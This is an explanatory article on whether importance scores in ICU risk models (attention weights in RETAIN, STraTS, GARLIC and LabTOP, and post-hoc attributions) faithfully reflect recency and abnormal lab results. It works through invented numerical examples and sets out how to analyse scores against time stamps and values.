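# Do importance scores in clinical time-series models track recency and abnormal lab values?

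## Patient records, risk models and importance scores

Clinical risk models are computer programs that use a patient's hospital record to estimate how likely the patient is to die, develop sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection) or have another outcome. Many use data from intensive care units (ICUs), where staff monitor very sick patients closely and record a lot. Many also give each entry in the record an importance score, a number for how much that entry mattered to the estimate. Software can highlight the entries with the highest scores, and clinicians and reviewers tend to read the highlights as the model's reasons.

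Suppose such a model puts a patient's risk of death at 80% after one day in intensive care, and its importance scores highlight a lactate result of 4.8 mmol/L from two hours earlier. Clinicians measure lactate, a product of energy metabolism, in the blood. Any intensive care doctor would want to see this result because higher levels are associated with higher mortality in the critically ill, though *How to use lactate levels to guide septic shock resuscitation* (Bakker and Singer, 2026) treats a raised level as an indicator of bodily stress rather than a direct sign that tissues lack oxygen.

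The 80% estimate might depend on the lactate value of 4.8. It might instead depend on somebody having ordered the test, since clinicians measure lactate when they suspect sepsis and, under the protocol covered in the 2026 review *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, measure it again if the first result is high. Or the estimate might depend mostly on the patient's age and failing kidneys, and the scoring method might highlight lactate because it favours late entries.

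### What a hospital record contains

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the records of one large American hospital. They include vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders and doses, procedures, billing codes and free-text notes, which are recorded at different intervals. In the ICU, heart rate and blood pressure are recorded throughout the day, but a laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. In the hospital data assembled for *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), most vital signs had a new entry every hour and most laboratory values had one a day.

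Such a record can be laid out as a grid with a row for each time and a column for each variable, but most of the cells will be empty. In one widely used ICU dataset, heart rate, the best-covered variable, is missing 23.4% of the time, and 22 of the 37 variables are missing more than 90% of the time (Nie, Wu and Kuo, 2026, *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations*).

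The gaps vary with how sick patients are and how they are treated. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who have severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. Johnson and colleagues plot the ICU stay of a patient with a cardiac arrest whose temperature readings are concentrated in the first part of the stay, because staff were controlling the patient's temperature then.

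Many modellers therefore drop the grid and store the record as a list of events. An event is a triplet:

(time, variable, value)

The lactate result above becomes (22, lactate, 4.8) if time is measured in hours from admission. The prediction time is when the model makes its estimate, here hour 24, and the model may use only events from before it. Recency is how short the gap is between the event and the prediction time, here two hours. Abnormality is how far the value is from a stated norm, which can be a laboratory's reference range, the population average or the patient's own usual level. Events without a value, such as some procedures, have recency but no abnormality.

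In *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series*, Tipirneni and Reddy (2022) feed triplets of this kind directly into their model. Their patients had an average of 401 events in the first 24 hours, spread over 129 variables. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the older approach, which cuts the record into regular intervals, merges the values within each interval and fills the empty cells with estimates. With this approach, a high importance score can attach to a value that nobody measured.

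### The usual datasets and what AUROC measures

Most published work draws on a handful of public datasets. One is MIMIC, a series of databases of de-identified patient records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019. The usual task is to predict death in hospital from the first 24 or 48 hours of ICU data. MIMIC-IV has grown between releases, and *M3*, a paper on a tool for querying it, reports 94,458 ICU stays in the current version.

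The other two come from open competitions run by PhysioNet, a repository of medical data. Entrants in the 2012 competition predicted death in hospital from the first two days in the ICU. Those in the 2019 competition made hourly predictions of sepsis, aiming to detect it at least six hours before onset, although Nie and colleagues and others simplify this task to one label per patient.

| Dataset | Size | Outcome | Share with the outcome | AUROC |
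|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012 | 11,988 ICU stays | Death in hospital | 14.2% | 0.85–0.88 |
| PhysioNet 2019 | 40,336 patients | Sepsis | 7.3% | 0.86–0.90 |
| MIMIC-III (benchmark subset) | 21,139 ICU stays | Death in hospital | 13.2% | 0.84–0.86 |
| MIMIC-IV (version 2.2) | 73,181 ICU stays | Death in hospital | 11.6% | 0.86–0.89 |

The sizes and shares come from Nie and colleagues and, for MIMIC-IV, from Johnson and colleagues. The last column gives the range of AUROC across six specialised neural networks that Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested in *TRIAGE* on their own selections from these datasets. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC figures can be safely compared only within one study. For example, the recurrent network GRU-D scores 0.871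 on PhysioNet 2012 in Jang and colleagues' table but 0.819 in the table that Nie and colleagues reproduce.

These four datasets also all include data from the same Boston hospital. The 2012 data come from MIMIC-II, an earlier release from that hospital, as *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research* records, and the hospital also supplied part of the 2019 data. A pattern found in all four may therefore reflect how one hospital orders its tests. In the 2019 competition, the algorithms generally did much worse at a third hospital system that had supplied no training data.

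A good AUROC does not show which events produced it. Nie and colleagues reduced each variable to four summary numbers, such as its mean and the average change between readings, and discarded the time stamps. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, then reached an AUROC of 0.857 on PhysioNet 2012 and 0.859 on MIMIC-III, matching networks that receive the full timing. They also replaced every value with a one or zero for whether a measurement existed. For sepsis prediction on PhysioNet 2019, that grid alone gave 0.942, against 0.956 with the values. Some of this performance may come from the length of the record, which the grid also encodes, and the grid reached only about 0.70 on the two mortality datasets. Still, an importance score could highlight a lactate of 4.8 in a sepsis model that gets most of its accuracy from whether lactate was measured at all.

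### How attention gives each event a weight

The best-known importance score is the attention weight. Attention is a way for a neural network to merge many events into one summary while letting some of them count for more than others. The network first turns each event i into a vector eᵢ, a list of numbers that encodes its time, variable and value. From that vector a small sub-network computes a raw score sᵢ, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then converts the raw scores into attention weights:

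αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The network uses them to average the vectors, giving h = Σᵢ αᵢeᵢ. In the simplest design, a final layer computes z = w·h + b, where w is a list of learned coefficients and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)) then converts z into a risk between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts all the network's internal numbers until the predicted risks fit the recorded outcomes. The attention weights are a by-product of this process, and no one specifies which events matter.

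The formula makes the weights relative. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves them unchanged, and an event's weight shrinks when more events enter the record, even if the event itself is unchanged. The average weight is one divided by the number of events. In a record of 401 events, that is about 0.0025, so a weight of 0.05 may look small but is about twenty times the average. Because weights have no sign, a high weight doesn't show whether the event raised or lowered the risk.

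### Weights, contributions and post-hoc attributions

In the simple design above, the output is the sum of a constant and one term per event: z = b + Σᵢ αᵢ(w·eᵢ). The term αᵢ(w·eᵢ) is the event's contribution, the signed amount it adds to the output. The attention weight αᵢ is one of its two factors. An invented record with three events and b = −2 shows how much an event's attention weight and its contribution can differ. Creatinine, in the second row, is a blood marker of kidney function.

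| Event | Raw score sᵢ | Attention weight αᵢ | w·eᵢ | Contribution | Output with all events minus output without this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 2 | 0.67 | 0.3 | +0.20 | −0.59 |
| Creatinine | 1 | 0.24 | 2.0 | +0.49 | +0.45 |
| Heart rate | 0 | 0.09 | −1.0 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

The contributions sum to 0.60, so z is −1.40 and the risk is 0.20. Lactate has by far the largest weight, but creatinine adds more than twice as much to the output. The last column shows that removing lactate from the record raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.31, even though lactate's contribution was positive. This happens because the softmax redistributes lactate's weight among the remaining events, and most of it goes to creatinine, which raises the risk more per unit of weight. These numbers for lactate are all correct, but they measure different things, and a chart labelled "importance" may show any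 of them.

Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* that attention weights need not represent the direct contributions of the inputs, because attention often operates on vectors that already contain information from other events. Tipirneni and Reddy built a second version of their model, I-STraTS, so that its output could be split into contributions. Its AUROC on MIMIC-III was slightly lower than the original model's (0.887 against 0.891).

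The last column of the table is an example of a post-hoc attribution, an importance score that a separate method computes after training. Such methods also work on models without attention. Jin and colleagues sort them into families. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Perturbation methods remove or alter an input and measure how the output changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the change that an input makes over all possible combinations of the other inputs.

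Most of these methods require the user to choose what to compare the event with. Integrated gradients, a popular gradient method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, and users often set the baseline to zero. If the modeller has rescaled lactate so that its average is zero, as Tipirneni and Reddy do with their measurements, that baseline represents an average lactate result rather than a patient whose lactate nobody measured. The attribution therefore does not show whether it mattered that the test was ordered.

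### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that readers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. An importance score for a hospital record is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect to matter, and faithful if it reflects what the prediction depends on.

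Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor, they argue, do better decisions by users establish faithfulness. They imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it classifies. They are equally sceptical of models described as interpretable by design, including attention models, and they regard faithfulness as a matter of degree. No one can observe faithfulness directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

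Clinical papers do not always distinguish whether an explanation makes medical sense from whether it is faithful to the model. Jang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to an existing mortality model and looked at a patient who survived. The patient had a full score for consciousness, which is reassuring, and low bicarbonate, which may be a concern, but the attributions had the wrong sign for both. They contrasted these attributions with the more sensible explanations from their own system. But a model can learn a wrong association, in which case a faithful attribution will look medically odd. They also erased the measurements cited in their own system's explanations and compared the effect with erasing the same number at random, which does bear on faithfulness.

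*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) scores the two properties separately. It measures plausibility by whether the top-scored entries coincide with severe readings on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure. Attention weights had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57 on this measure, where 0.5 means no relation. The common impression that attention picks out abnormal results therefore needs checking for each model before trying to explain it.

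### The difficulty with recent and abnormal results

A clinician would look at recent and abnormal results anyway, so high importance scores for these results will look right to almost any medical reader, whether or not the model's prediction depends on them.

Tipirneni and Reddy's case study for I-STraTS is a fair example. An 85-year-old woman died on the sixth day after her admission to the ICU. Using 380 measurements from the first day, the model put her risk of death in hospital at 0.94. Age had the largest average contribution, followed by lactate, which had ranged from 1.7 to 6.4 mmol/L, and then by LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases. The discharge summary listed cardiac arrest as the cause of death, and Tipirneni and Reddy argue from plausibility, noting that high lactate and LDH go with cardiac arrest. The contributions are at least real terms in the model's sum, unlike bare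 attention weights, but as the invented record showed, a term can differ from the effect of removing the event, even in sign.

We can't settle the question from medical knowledge either, because recent results are informative. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) predicted death from little more than the latest value of each variable and reached an AUROC of 0.849 in MIMIC-IV. Adding summaries of the whole 48 hours raised it to 0.870, and adding when and how often staff took measurements raised it to 0.876. When Pike removed the last 12 hours of measurements from patients in other hospitals, performance fell more than when the same number of measurements were removed at random.

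A well-trained model should depend on late results to some extent, so a high score for a late result may be accurate. But a scoring method that favours late entries because of how it works would produce the same chart, as would a model that depends on the ordering of tests while the scoring method assigns importance to their values.

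## How a model produces one score per event

In the simplest attention design, the vector for a lactate result contains only that event's time, variable and value, so a high weight on the vector is a high weight on the result. Most published models have additional layers before the attention step that copy information from one event into the vectors of others. The attention weight then applies to a position in the record whose vector may hold information from many events.

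A made-up record with two events shows how misleading this can be. One layer leaves the lactate vector unchanged and turns the heart rate vector into a mixture of 80% lactate and 20% heart rate. The attention layer then gives the heart rate position a weight of 0.9 and the lactate position a weight of 0.1. Heart rate would appear far above lactate in a chart of these weights, but the summary used for the prediction is 82% lactate (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) and 18% heart rate. In a real network, the mixing also involves learned matrices and nonlinear functions, so this arithmetic would give only a rough idea of the true shares.

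Recurrent networks and transformers, two common types of network, both mix information from different events. A recurrent network reads the record in time order and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Its state at hour 20 contains information from all the hours before, so a high attention weight at hour 20 may be due to a result from hour 5. Because information only moves forward, this error always places importance too late. A transformer is a stack of attention layers, and in each layer every event's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others. The error can therefore place importance too early or too late, unless the designers block attention to later events.

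### Recurrent networks that only compute the weights

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a recurrent model to avoid this problem. Their task was to predict from 18 months of visits whether a primary care patient would receive a diagnosis of heart failure. An event in their data is a code for a diagnosis, drug or procedure at a particular visit, and it has no measured value. The model, also called RETAIN, works in five steps:

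1. Each visit j enters as a list xⱼ of zeros and ones, with one entry for each of 615 groups of codes. The model converts it into a vector vⱼ = Exⱼ. The matrix E has one learned column Eₖ per code, so vⱼ is the sum of the columns for the codes recorded at that visit. Nothing from other visits enters.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest and computes a raw score for each. A softmax converts these into visit weights αⱼ, which sum to one over the visits.
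3. Another recurrent network, also reading backwards, computes a list βⱼ of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each coordinate of vⱼ. These variable weights don't have to sum to anything.
4. The model forms the summary c = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
5. The output is z = w·c + b, which the usual formula converts into a risk.

The recurrent networks therefore affect only the weights, and the vectors in the sum stay separate. This lets Choi and colleagues split the output into one signed contribution for each code k at each visit j:

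ωⱼₖ = αⱼ · w·(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) · xⱼₖ

The contributions and the constant b add up exactly to z. Suppose, for example, that w = (2, 1) and the column for some diagnosis is (1, 2). The patient has this diagnosis on record at two visits.

| Visit | αⱼ | βⱼ | Contribution of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.6 | (0.1, −0.4) | −0.36 |
| June | 0.2 | (0.9, 0.5) | +0.56 |

The March visit has three times the attention weight (α) of the June visit, but the diagnosis raises the output in June and lowers it in March. A chart of α alone would not show this. Choi and colleagues write that α shows which visit was influential but not why.

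The design barely reduced accuracy. RETAIN reached an AUROC of 0.871, the same as a two-layer recurrent network without attention, while a recurrent network with ordinary attention over its hidden states reached 0.862.

The contribution formula is limited because it treats α and β as fixed, although both depend on the patient's whole history. Choi and colleagues show the consequences in one patient, who had skin problems at first and heart problems later. RETAIN put the risk of heart failure at 24.7%. When they reversed the order of the visits, the risk dropped to 9.0%. This version of the model received no time stamps and the visit vectors don't depend on order, so the whole difference came from the weights. When they instead added two types of heart rhythm drug to the original record, the risk fell to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions of their own. The contributions of heart valve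 disease and rhythm disturbance at the last visit also shrank, although those codes had not changed, so part of the drugs' effect appeared in the chart under the diagnoses.

RETAIN can also take measured values, and then xⱼₖ is the value itself. If the values are rescaled to an average of zero, an average lactate result contributes nothing, however large its weights. For fixed weights, the contribution grows in proportion to the result's distance from the average. Multiplying by the value should therefore be enough to produce some relation between RETAIN's contributions and abnormality.

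### Separate weights for each variable

Another way to keep hidden states out of the scores is to put the attention layer first. Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, did this with ICU stays from MIMIC-III. They divided each stay into days, up to a maximum of 14, and predicted for each day whether the patient had sepsis, had a heart attack or received the antibiotic vancomycin. For every variable k, the model takes the list xₖ of its 14 daily values and computes

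aₖ = softmax(Wₖxₖ) and yₖ = aₖ ⊙ xₖ

The learned matrix Wₖ converts the variable's 14 daily values into 14 raw scores, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one over the days. The model multiplies each day's value by its weight and passes the results to a recurrent network. This variable-level attention applies its weights to the inputs rather than to hidden states.

The inputs, however, are daily summaries. The 225 variables include each measurement's average, maximum, minimum and spread, so a weight applies to a summary such as the day's highest lactate, not to each individual result. Kaji and colleagues replaced missing values with the variable's median. They did the same with values above the 95th percentile to remove recording errors, so real extreme results also reached the attention layer as the median.

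Wₖ combines all 14 daily values, so the weight of day 3 can change with the value on day 10. RETAIN computes new weights for each prediction time, whereas this model uses one set of weights for all the daily predictions in a stay. Kaji and colleagues hid the later days from the model when they tested next-day prediction. A map computed from the full 14 days also uses those later days, and it should not be read as an explanation of the prediction on any one day.

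Short stays cause another difficulty. Kaji and colleagues filled out stays shorter than 14 days with zeros and removed the empty days only after the attention layer. The softmax gives some weight to every entry, including zeros, so in a three-day stay the eleven empty days would take a share of each variable's weight, and the weights for the three real days would add up to less than one.

The most important consequence of this design is that the map can't show whether lactate mattered more than heart rate. Each variable's weights total one, even if the recurrent network ignores that variable completely, so the map can only show on which days a variable had most of its weight. In Kaji and colleagues' heart attack model, age has the same total weight as every other variable, and only the spread of that weight over the days can differ. They nevertheless observe that the model attended less to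 age than to other features, and they suggest that this is because all the patients in its training data had had a heart attack.

### The effect of normalisation

Dividing by a sum so that weights add up to one is called normalisation, and designers can choose which events go into the sum. The next table shows the same invented raw scores normalised in three ways: separately for each variable, separately for each time, and over the whole record.

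| Event | Raw score | Per variable | Per time | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, hour 22 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Lactate, hour 6 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Heart rate, hour 22 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Heart rate, hour 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Temperature, hour 6 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Temperature has the lowest raw score, but normalising per variable gives it the highest possible weight because staff measured it only once. Normalising per time gives the two heart rate readings different weights despite their equal raw scores, because the reading at hour 22 shares its hour with a high-scoring lactate. Only the last column keeps all five events in the order of their raw scores.

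Recency and abnormality need different comparisons. To test whether weights rise towards the prediction time, one can compare events of the same variable, with weights normalised per variable or over the whole record. Normalisation per time does not work for this test because it gives every hour the same total. Normalisation per variable is useless for testing whether lactate outranks heart rate. Charts can create the same problem even if the model does not, because software often rescales the colours within each row.

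When a model normalises weights over the whole record, a variable with many readings can have a large total weight even if each reading has a small one. In a record with 48 heart rates weighted 0.01 each and two lactates weighted 0.10 each, heart rate has the larger total (0.48 against 0.20), but lactate has the larger weight per event. Which variable appears most important therefore depends on whether the analyst adds the weights or averages them.

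### One set of weights for the whole record

The transformer by Tipirneni and Reddy, called STraTS, normalises in this last way. It turns each triplet into a vector that is the sum of three parts:

eᵢ = e(variable) + e(value) + e(time)

The part for the variable comes from a table with one learned vector per variable. A small neural network computes the part for the value, and another computes the part for the time. Two transformer layers then mix the events and return a new vector cᵢ for each event. Each layer has four attention heads, separate sets of attention weights that let the layer combine events in several ways at once.

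The importance score comes from a further step called fusion attention. A small network computes a raw score from each cᵢ, and a softmax over all events in the record gives the weights αᵢ. The summary is Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ. The mixing problem fully applies to these weights, since both the raw scores and the vectors cᵢ contain information from the whole record. The patient's age and sex enter through a separate path and get no attention weight, so a chart of α can't show how much of the risk came from age.

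The interpretable version, I-STraTS, keeps the weights but applies them to the original vectors:

z = b + Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ + Σᵢ αᵢ(w·eᵢ)

Here dⱼ are the demographic entries, each with its own coefficient wⱼ, and w contains the coefficients for the event vectors. Each event contributes αᵢ(w·eᵢ), as in the simplest attention design, and this contribution can be compared with that of age. As in RETAIN, other events can influence an event's contribution only through its weight αᵢ.

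On PhysioNet 2012, as on MIMIC-III, Tipirneni and Reddy found that I-STraTS was slightly less accurate than STraTS (AUROC 0.833 versus 0.839). They had first trained both models to forecast upcoming measurements, and this pretraining raised accuracy more than the restriction in I-STraTS lowered it. On MIMIC-III, I-STraTS with pretraining (0.887) did better than STraTS without it (0.881).

The formula for eᵢ allows a finer analysis than the total contributions that Tipirneni and Reddy report. Because eᵢ is a sum, the contribution also splits into three terms:

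αᵢ · w·e(variable) + αᵢ · w·e(value) + αᵢ · w·e(time)

The three parts correspond to the test, its result and its time. Their absolute sizes mean little, because training could move a constant from one part to another without changing any prediction. Differences are more informative. If an analyst changes a lactate result from 4.8 to 1.0 at the same hour, the variable and time parts stay the same, so the contribution can change only through the value part and the weight.

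The model is also restricted because one network computes the value part for all variables, from values rescaled to a common scale. A lactate and a consciousness score that are each two standard deviations above average therefore have the same value part, although a high lactate is worrying and a high consciousness score is reassuring. For a fixed weight, a higher value must move the output in the same direction for both. I-STraTS can treat them differently only by changing αᵢ as the value changes. An attention weight that rises with lactate may therefore partly represent the direction of risk, so one can't read it simply as a measure of how much the result mattered.

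### Tracing weights back through several layers

A designer who wants to keep the mixing layers can try to follow the weights backwards through them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, do this for a network with several kinds of attention. GARLIC works on a grid of signals (their term for variables) and time steps. It fills each empty cell with an estimate that starts at the last measured value and drifts towards the population average, and it adds a flag for whether the value is real. The prediction then takes these steps:

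1. For each signal, attention over a short window combines the current cell with the few before it. The window reaches back two steps on PhysioNet 2012 and eight hours on PhysioNet 2019.
2. A graph, which is a learned matrix G with one number for each pair of signals, mixes the signals at each time step.
3. Signal attention gives each signal a weight S(k, t) at time t. These weights sum to one over the signals at that time.
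4. A recurrent network reads the resulting summaries in time order.
5. Temporal attention combines the states of the recurrent network across times, with weights T(u, t). The model averages the result over time and passes it to a classifier.

The importance score starts with the product of the two later kinds of attention:

s(k, u) = Σₜ T(u, t) · S(k, t)

The next equation sends these scores back through the graph and the windows:

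a(k, t) = Σⱼ [Gᵀs](k, t+j) · B(k, t+j, t)

B(k, t+j, t) is the weight that the window ending at time t+j gives to time t. If blood pressure received information from heart rate through the graph, heart rate now receives part of blood pressure's score. After this step the scores no longer sum to one over anything, because G isn't normalised.

The last equation deals with the estimated cells. A score for a value that nobody measured would make no sense to a clinician, so Wang and colleagues add up the scores of all the estimated cells of a signal and spread the total evenly over the cells with real measurements:

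final score = a(k, t) + (sum of a over the estimated cells of k) / (number of measured cells of k)

This step can largely determine the final scores, because 94.8% of the cells are empty in their version of PhysioNet 2012 and 98.1% in MIMIC-III. Suppose every cell in a 24-hour grid has a score of 0.01. If staff measured lactate in two of the hours, the 22 estimated cells add 0.11 to each real result, raising its score to 0.12. If they recorded heart rate in 22 of the hours, each reading's score rises only to about 0.011. The lactate results now look eleven times as important as the heart rates, only because there are fewer of them. Wang and colleagues noticed in their case studies that rarely measured signals get high scores per measurement, which they attribute to the model relying more on scarce information. The even spreading would produce the same pattern in a model that did not rely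 more on scarce information.

Spreading scores evenly also blurs the timing. The estimate at hour 10 comes from measurements before hour 10, but a measurement at hour 23 gets an equal share of that estimate's score. Wang and colleagues therefore leave this step out of the charts that show changes over time. They also rescale the scores within each signal in those charts, so the colours can't be compared between signals.

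Wang and colleagues describe the final scores as fully consistent with the model's forward computation, but none of the three equations contains a term for the recurrent network. The state at hour 20 includes information from earlier hours, but the trace assigns the state's weight as if all its information came from hour 20. This omission is substantial because removing the recurrent network and retraining lowered the AUROC on PhysioNet 2019 from 0.910 to 0.753, the largest loss for any component they removed on that dataset. The trace also leaves out the classifier, so readers can't tell from a score whether an entry raised or lowered the risk.

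The graph also differed from one training run to the next, which Wang and colleagues attribute to many different graphs filling in missing values equally well. Because the scores depend on the graph, two runs with similar predictions could give different scores, so it would be sensible to compute them for several runs.

The printed equations are ambiguous in two places, so anyone reimplementing the method should consult the released code. The formula for s combines the temporal weight for one time with the signal weights for all times, although the text calls it an element-by-element product. The last equation gives the spread-out share to the estimated cells, but the text and appendix give it to the measured ones, which is the version described here.

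### Averaging attention maps over heads and layers

Many newer models treat a hospital record much as a language model treats a text. *LabTOP* (Im, Oh and Choi, 2025) uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict laboratory test results. It represents each event as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or special markers. A creatinine of 1.23 mg/dL becomes four tokens for the time, followed by tokens for the event type, the test name, each digit, the unit and the end of the event. The model generates each result one token at a time, given the earlier events and the name of the test.

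LabTOP has no fusion step with a single weight per event. It has 12 layers with 8 heads each, so for every token it writes there are 96 sets of attention weights over the preceding tokens. Im and colleagues average them:

A = (1/12) Σₗ (1/8) Σₕ A(l, h)

Here A(l, h) contains the weights of head h in layer l. The method also averages the weights over the tokens of the predicted result, then adds them up across all the tokens of each earlier event to get that event's score.

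The average weights all heads equally, although the later layers may use one head's output heavily and another's hardly at all. A weak tendency across many heads can therefore outweigh a decisive signal in one. Suppose that one of 96 heads puts its entire weight on the last insulin dose and determines the prediction. That head adds only 1/96, or about 0.01, to the dose's score. If the other 95 heads each put a weight of 0.03 on the most recent event by default and almost none on the dose, the most recent event scores about 0.03 and ranks above the dose.

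In the first layer, each position contains only its own token, but from the second layer on it also contains information from earlier tokens. An average over 12 layers therefore combines weights on vectors that mostly represent a single token with weights on vectors that may summarise much of the record. An analyst with all 96 maps can at least check whether the ranking of events stays the same across layers and heads.

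Adding up the scores of an event's tokens favors longer events. If every token gets equal attention, an event of 20 tokens scores twice as high as one of 10, so a test with a long name and several digits scores higher than one with a short name. Averaging over an event's tokens would remove this advantage, but it would also dilute the score of an event whose importance lies in a single digit.

The scores of the earlier events sum to less than one because part of the attention goes to the patient's demographic details and to the tokens of the test that the model is predicting. The model also takes at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so Im and colleagues cut longer records into pieces. An event in one piece can't receive attention when the model predicts a result in another. In a long stay, the admission period may therefore score low only because it is in a different piece from the predicted result.

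Im and colleagues support these scores with a single prediction of blood glucose. The previous result was 103 mg/dL, and a dose of insulin, which lowers glucose, received a relatively high score. The model predicted a decrease, and the next measurement was lower. They conclude that the model makes effective use of relevant earlier events. The example is plausible, but the score has no sign, so it doesn't show that the insulin lowered the prediction. They also did not report what the model predicts without the insulin.

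### The designs compared

| Design | Score of an event | Weights sum to one over | Do the scored vectors mix events? | Direction of effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | αⱼ · w·(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) · xⱼₖ | Visits (α only) | No, but the weights depend on all visits | Yes |
| Variable-level attention | Entry of aₖ for the day | Days, separately for each variable | No, but the weights depend on all days of that variable | No |
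| STraTS | αᵢ | All events in the record | Yes | No |
| I-STraTS | αᵢ(w·eᵢ) | All events in the record (α only) | No, but the weights depend on all events | Yes |
| GARLIC | Signal weight times temporal weight, traced back through the graph and windows | Signals at each time, and times; the final scores have no fixed sum | Yes | No |
| LabTOP | Average of 96 attention maps, added up over the event's tokens | All tokens read so far, including those of the test being predicted | Yes, from the second layer on | No |

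## How to compare scores with time stamps and measured values

To find out whether a model's scores follow recency or abnormality, an analyst first lists the events in a table, one per row, as shown below for an invented patient. The column h gives the hours between the event and the prediction time. The standardised value z is the number of standard deviations by which a result lies above or below the average for its variable. Abnormality here is the absolute value |z|, which treats the population average as the norm.

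| Variable | h | z | Abnormality | Attention weight | Weight × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.134 | 0.80 |
| Creatinine | 18 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.28 |
| Heart rate | 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 1.20 |
| Potassium | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.164 | 0.98 |
| Heart rate | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 | 1.47 |
| Sodium | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.210 | 1.26 |

The weights are the softmax of a made-up raw score, s = −0.1h + 0.5|z|. Each additional hour of age lowers an event's raw score by 0.1, and each standard deviation of abnormality raises it by 0.5. A sound analysis should recover these two numbers from the weights. A real table contains events from many patients, so it also needs a patient ID column, and it should keep each result in its original units.

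### Filling the table

The analyst has to choose one prediction time per patient, because a model that updates its risk estimate every hour produces a new set of scores every hour. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) counts one score for every combination of prediction time, input time, variable and outcome. A seven-day stay with hourly predictions therefore has 168 × 168 = 28,224 scores per variable for a single outcome. According to the same paper, a heatmap for one time step often contains scores influenced by later observations, particularly with methods that remove or shuffle inputs. It is safest to cut the record at the prediction time before running the model, because hiding the later columns of a finished heatmap doesn't remove the influence of those observations on the remaining scores.

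A comparison of scores with recency should count time backwards from the prediction. Kaji and colleagues averaged their attention maps over patients by day of the ICU stay, but day 3 may be the last day for one patient and an early day for another, so this average can't show whether the scores track recency. For a few example patients, they also identified the variables with the highest weights on the day of the first sepsis, heart attack or vancomycin dose and 24 and 48 hours before it, which is closer to counting back from the prediction.

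The table needs a score for every variable at every time stamp, and some attention weights don't provide one. Xue, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent glucose management in hospitalized patients*, predict blood glucose from windows of eight readings taken 15 minutes apart. Their attention step weights the 32 channels of a hidden layer, and no channel corresponds to a particular reading. *HyMaTE* (2025) does extract the scores the table needs, and illustrates them with one patient, an 82-year-old man who died on his fourth day in the ICU. Pooling all the test patients in the table would show whether his pattern is typical.

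### Scaling scores against equal weights

The last column of the invented table shows each weight multiplied by the number of events in the record. A value of 1 means the event has the weight it would have if all events counted equally. Lactate, at 0.80, has 20% less than an equal share, and the later heart rate has 47% more.

Without this step, weights from records of different lengths aren't comparable. *DeepSOFA*, a system that updates its estimate of an ICU patient's risk of death every hour, spreads a total weight of one across all the preceding hours. A weight of 0.20 is an equal share when there are five hours but 2.4 times an equal share when there are twelve, and a chart of the raw weights would not show this difference.

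The analyst multiplies each weight by the number of entries in the set whose weights sum to one. In Kaji and colleagues' model, that is the number of days in the variable's row. If the scores have no fixed sum, the analyst can divide each score by the patient's average score. When scores do sum to one, this gives the same result as multiplying by the number of events. For signed contributions, the analyst should divide by the average absolute value, because positive and negative contributions cancel in an ordinary average.

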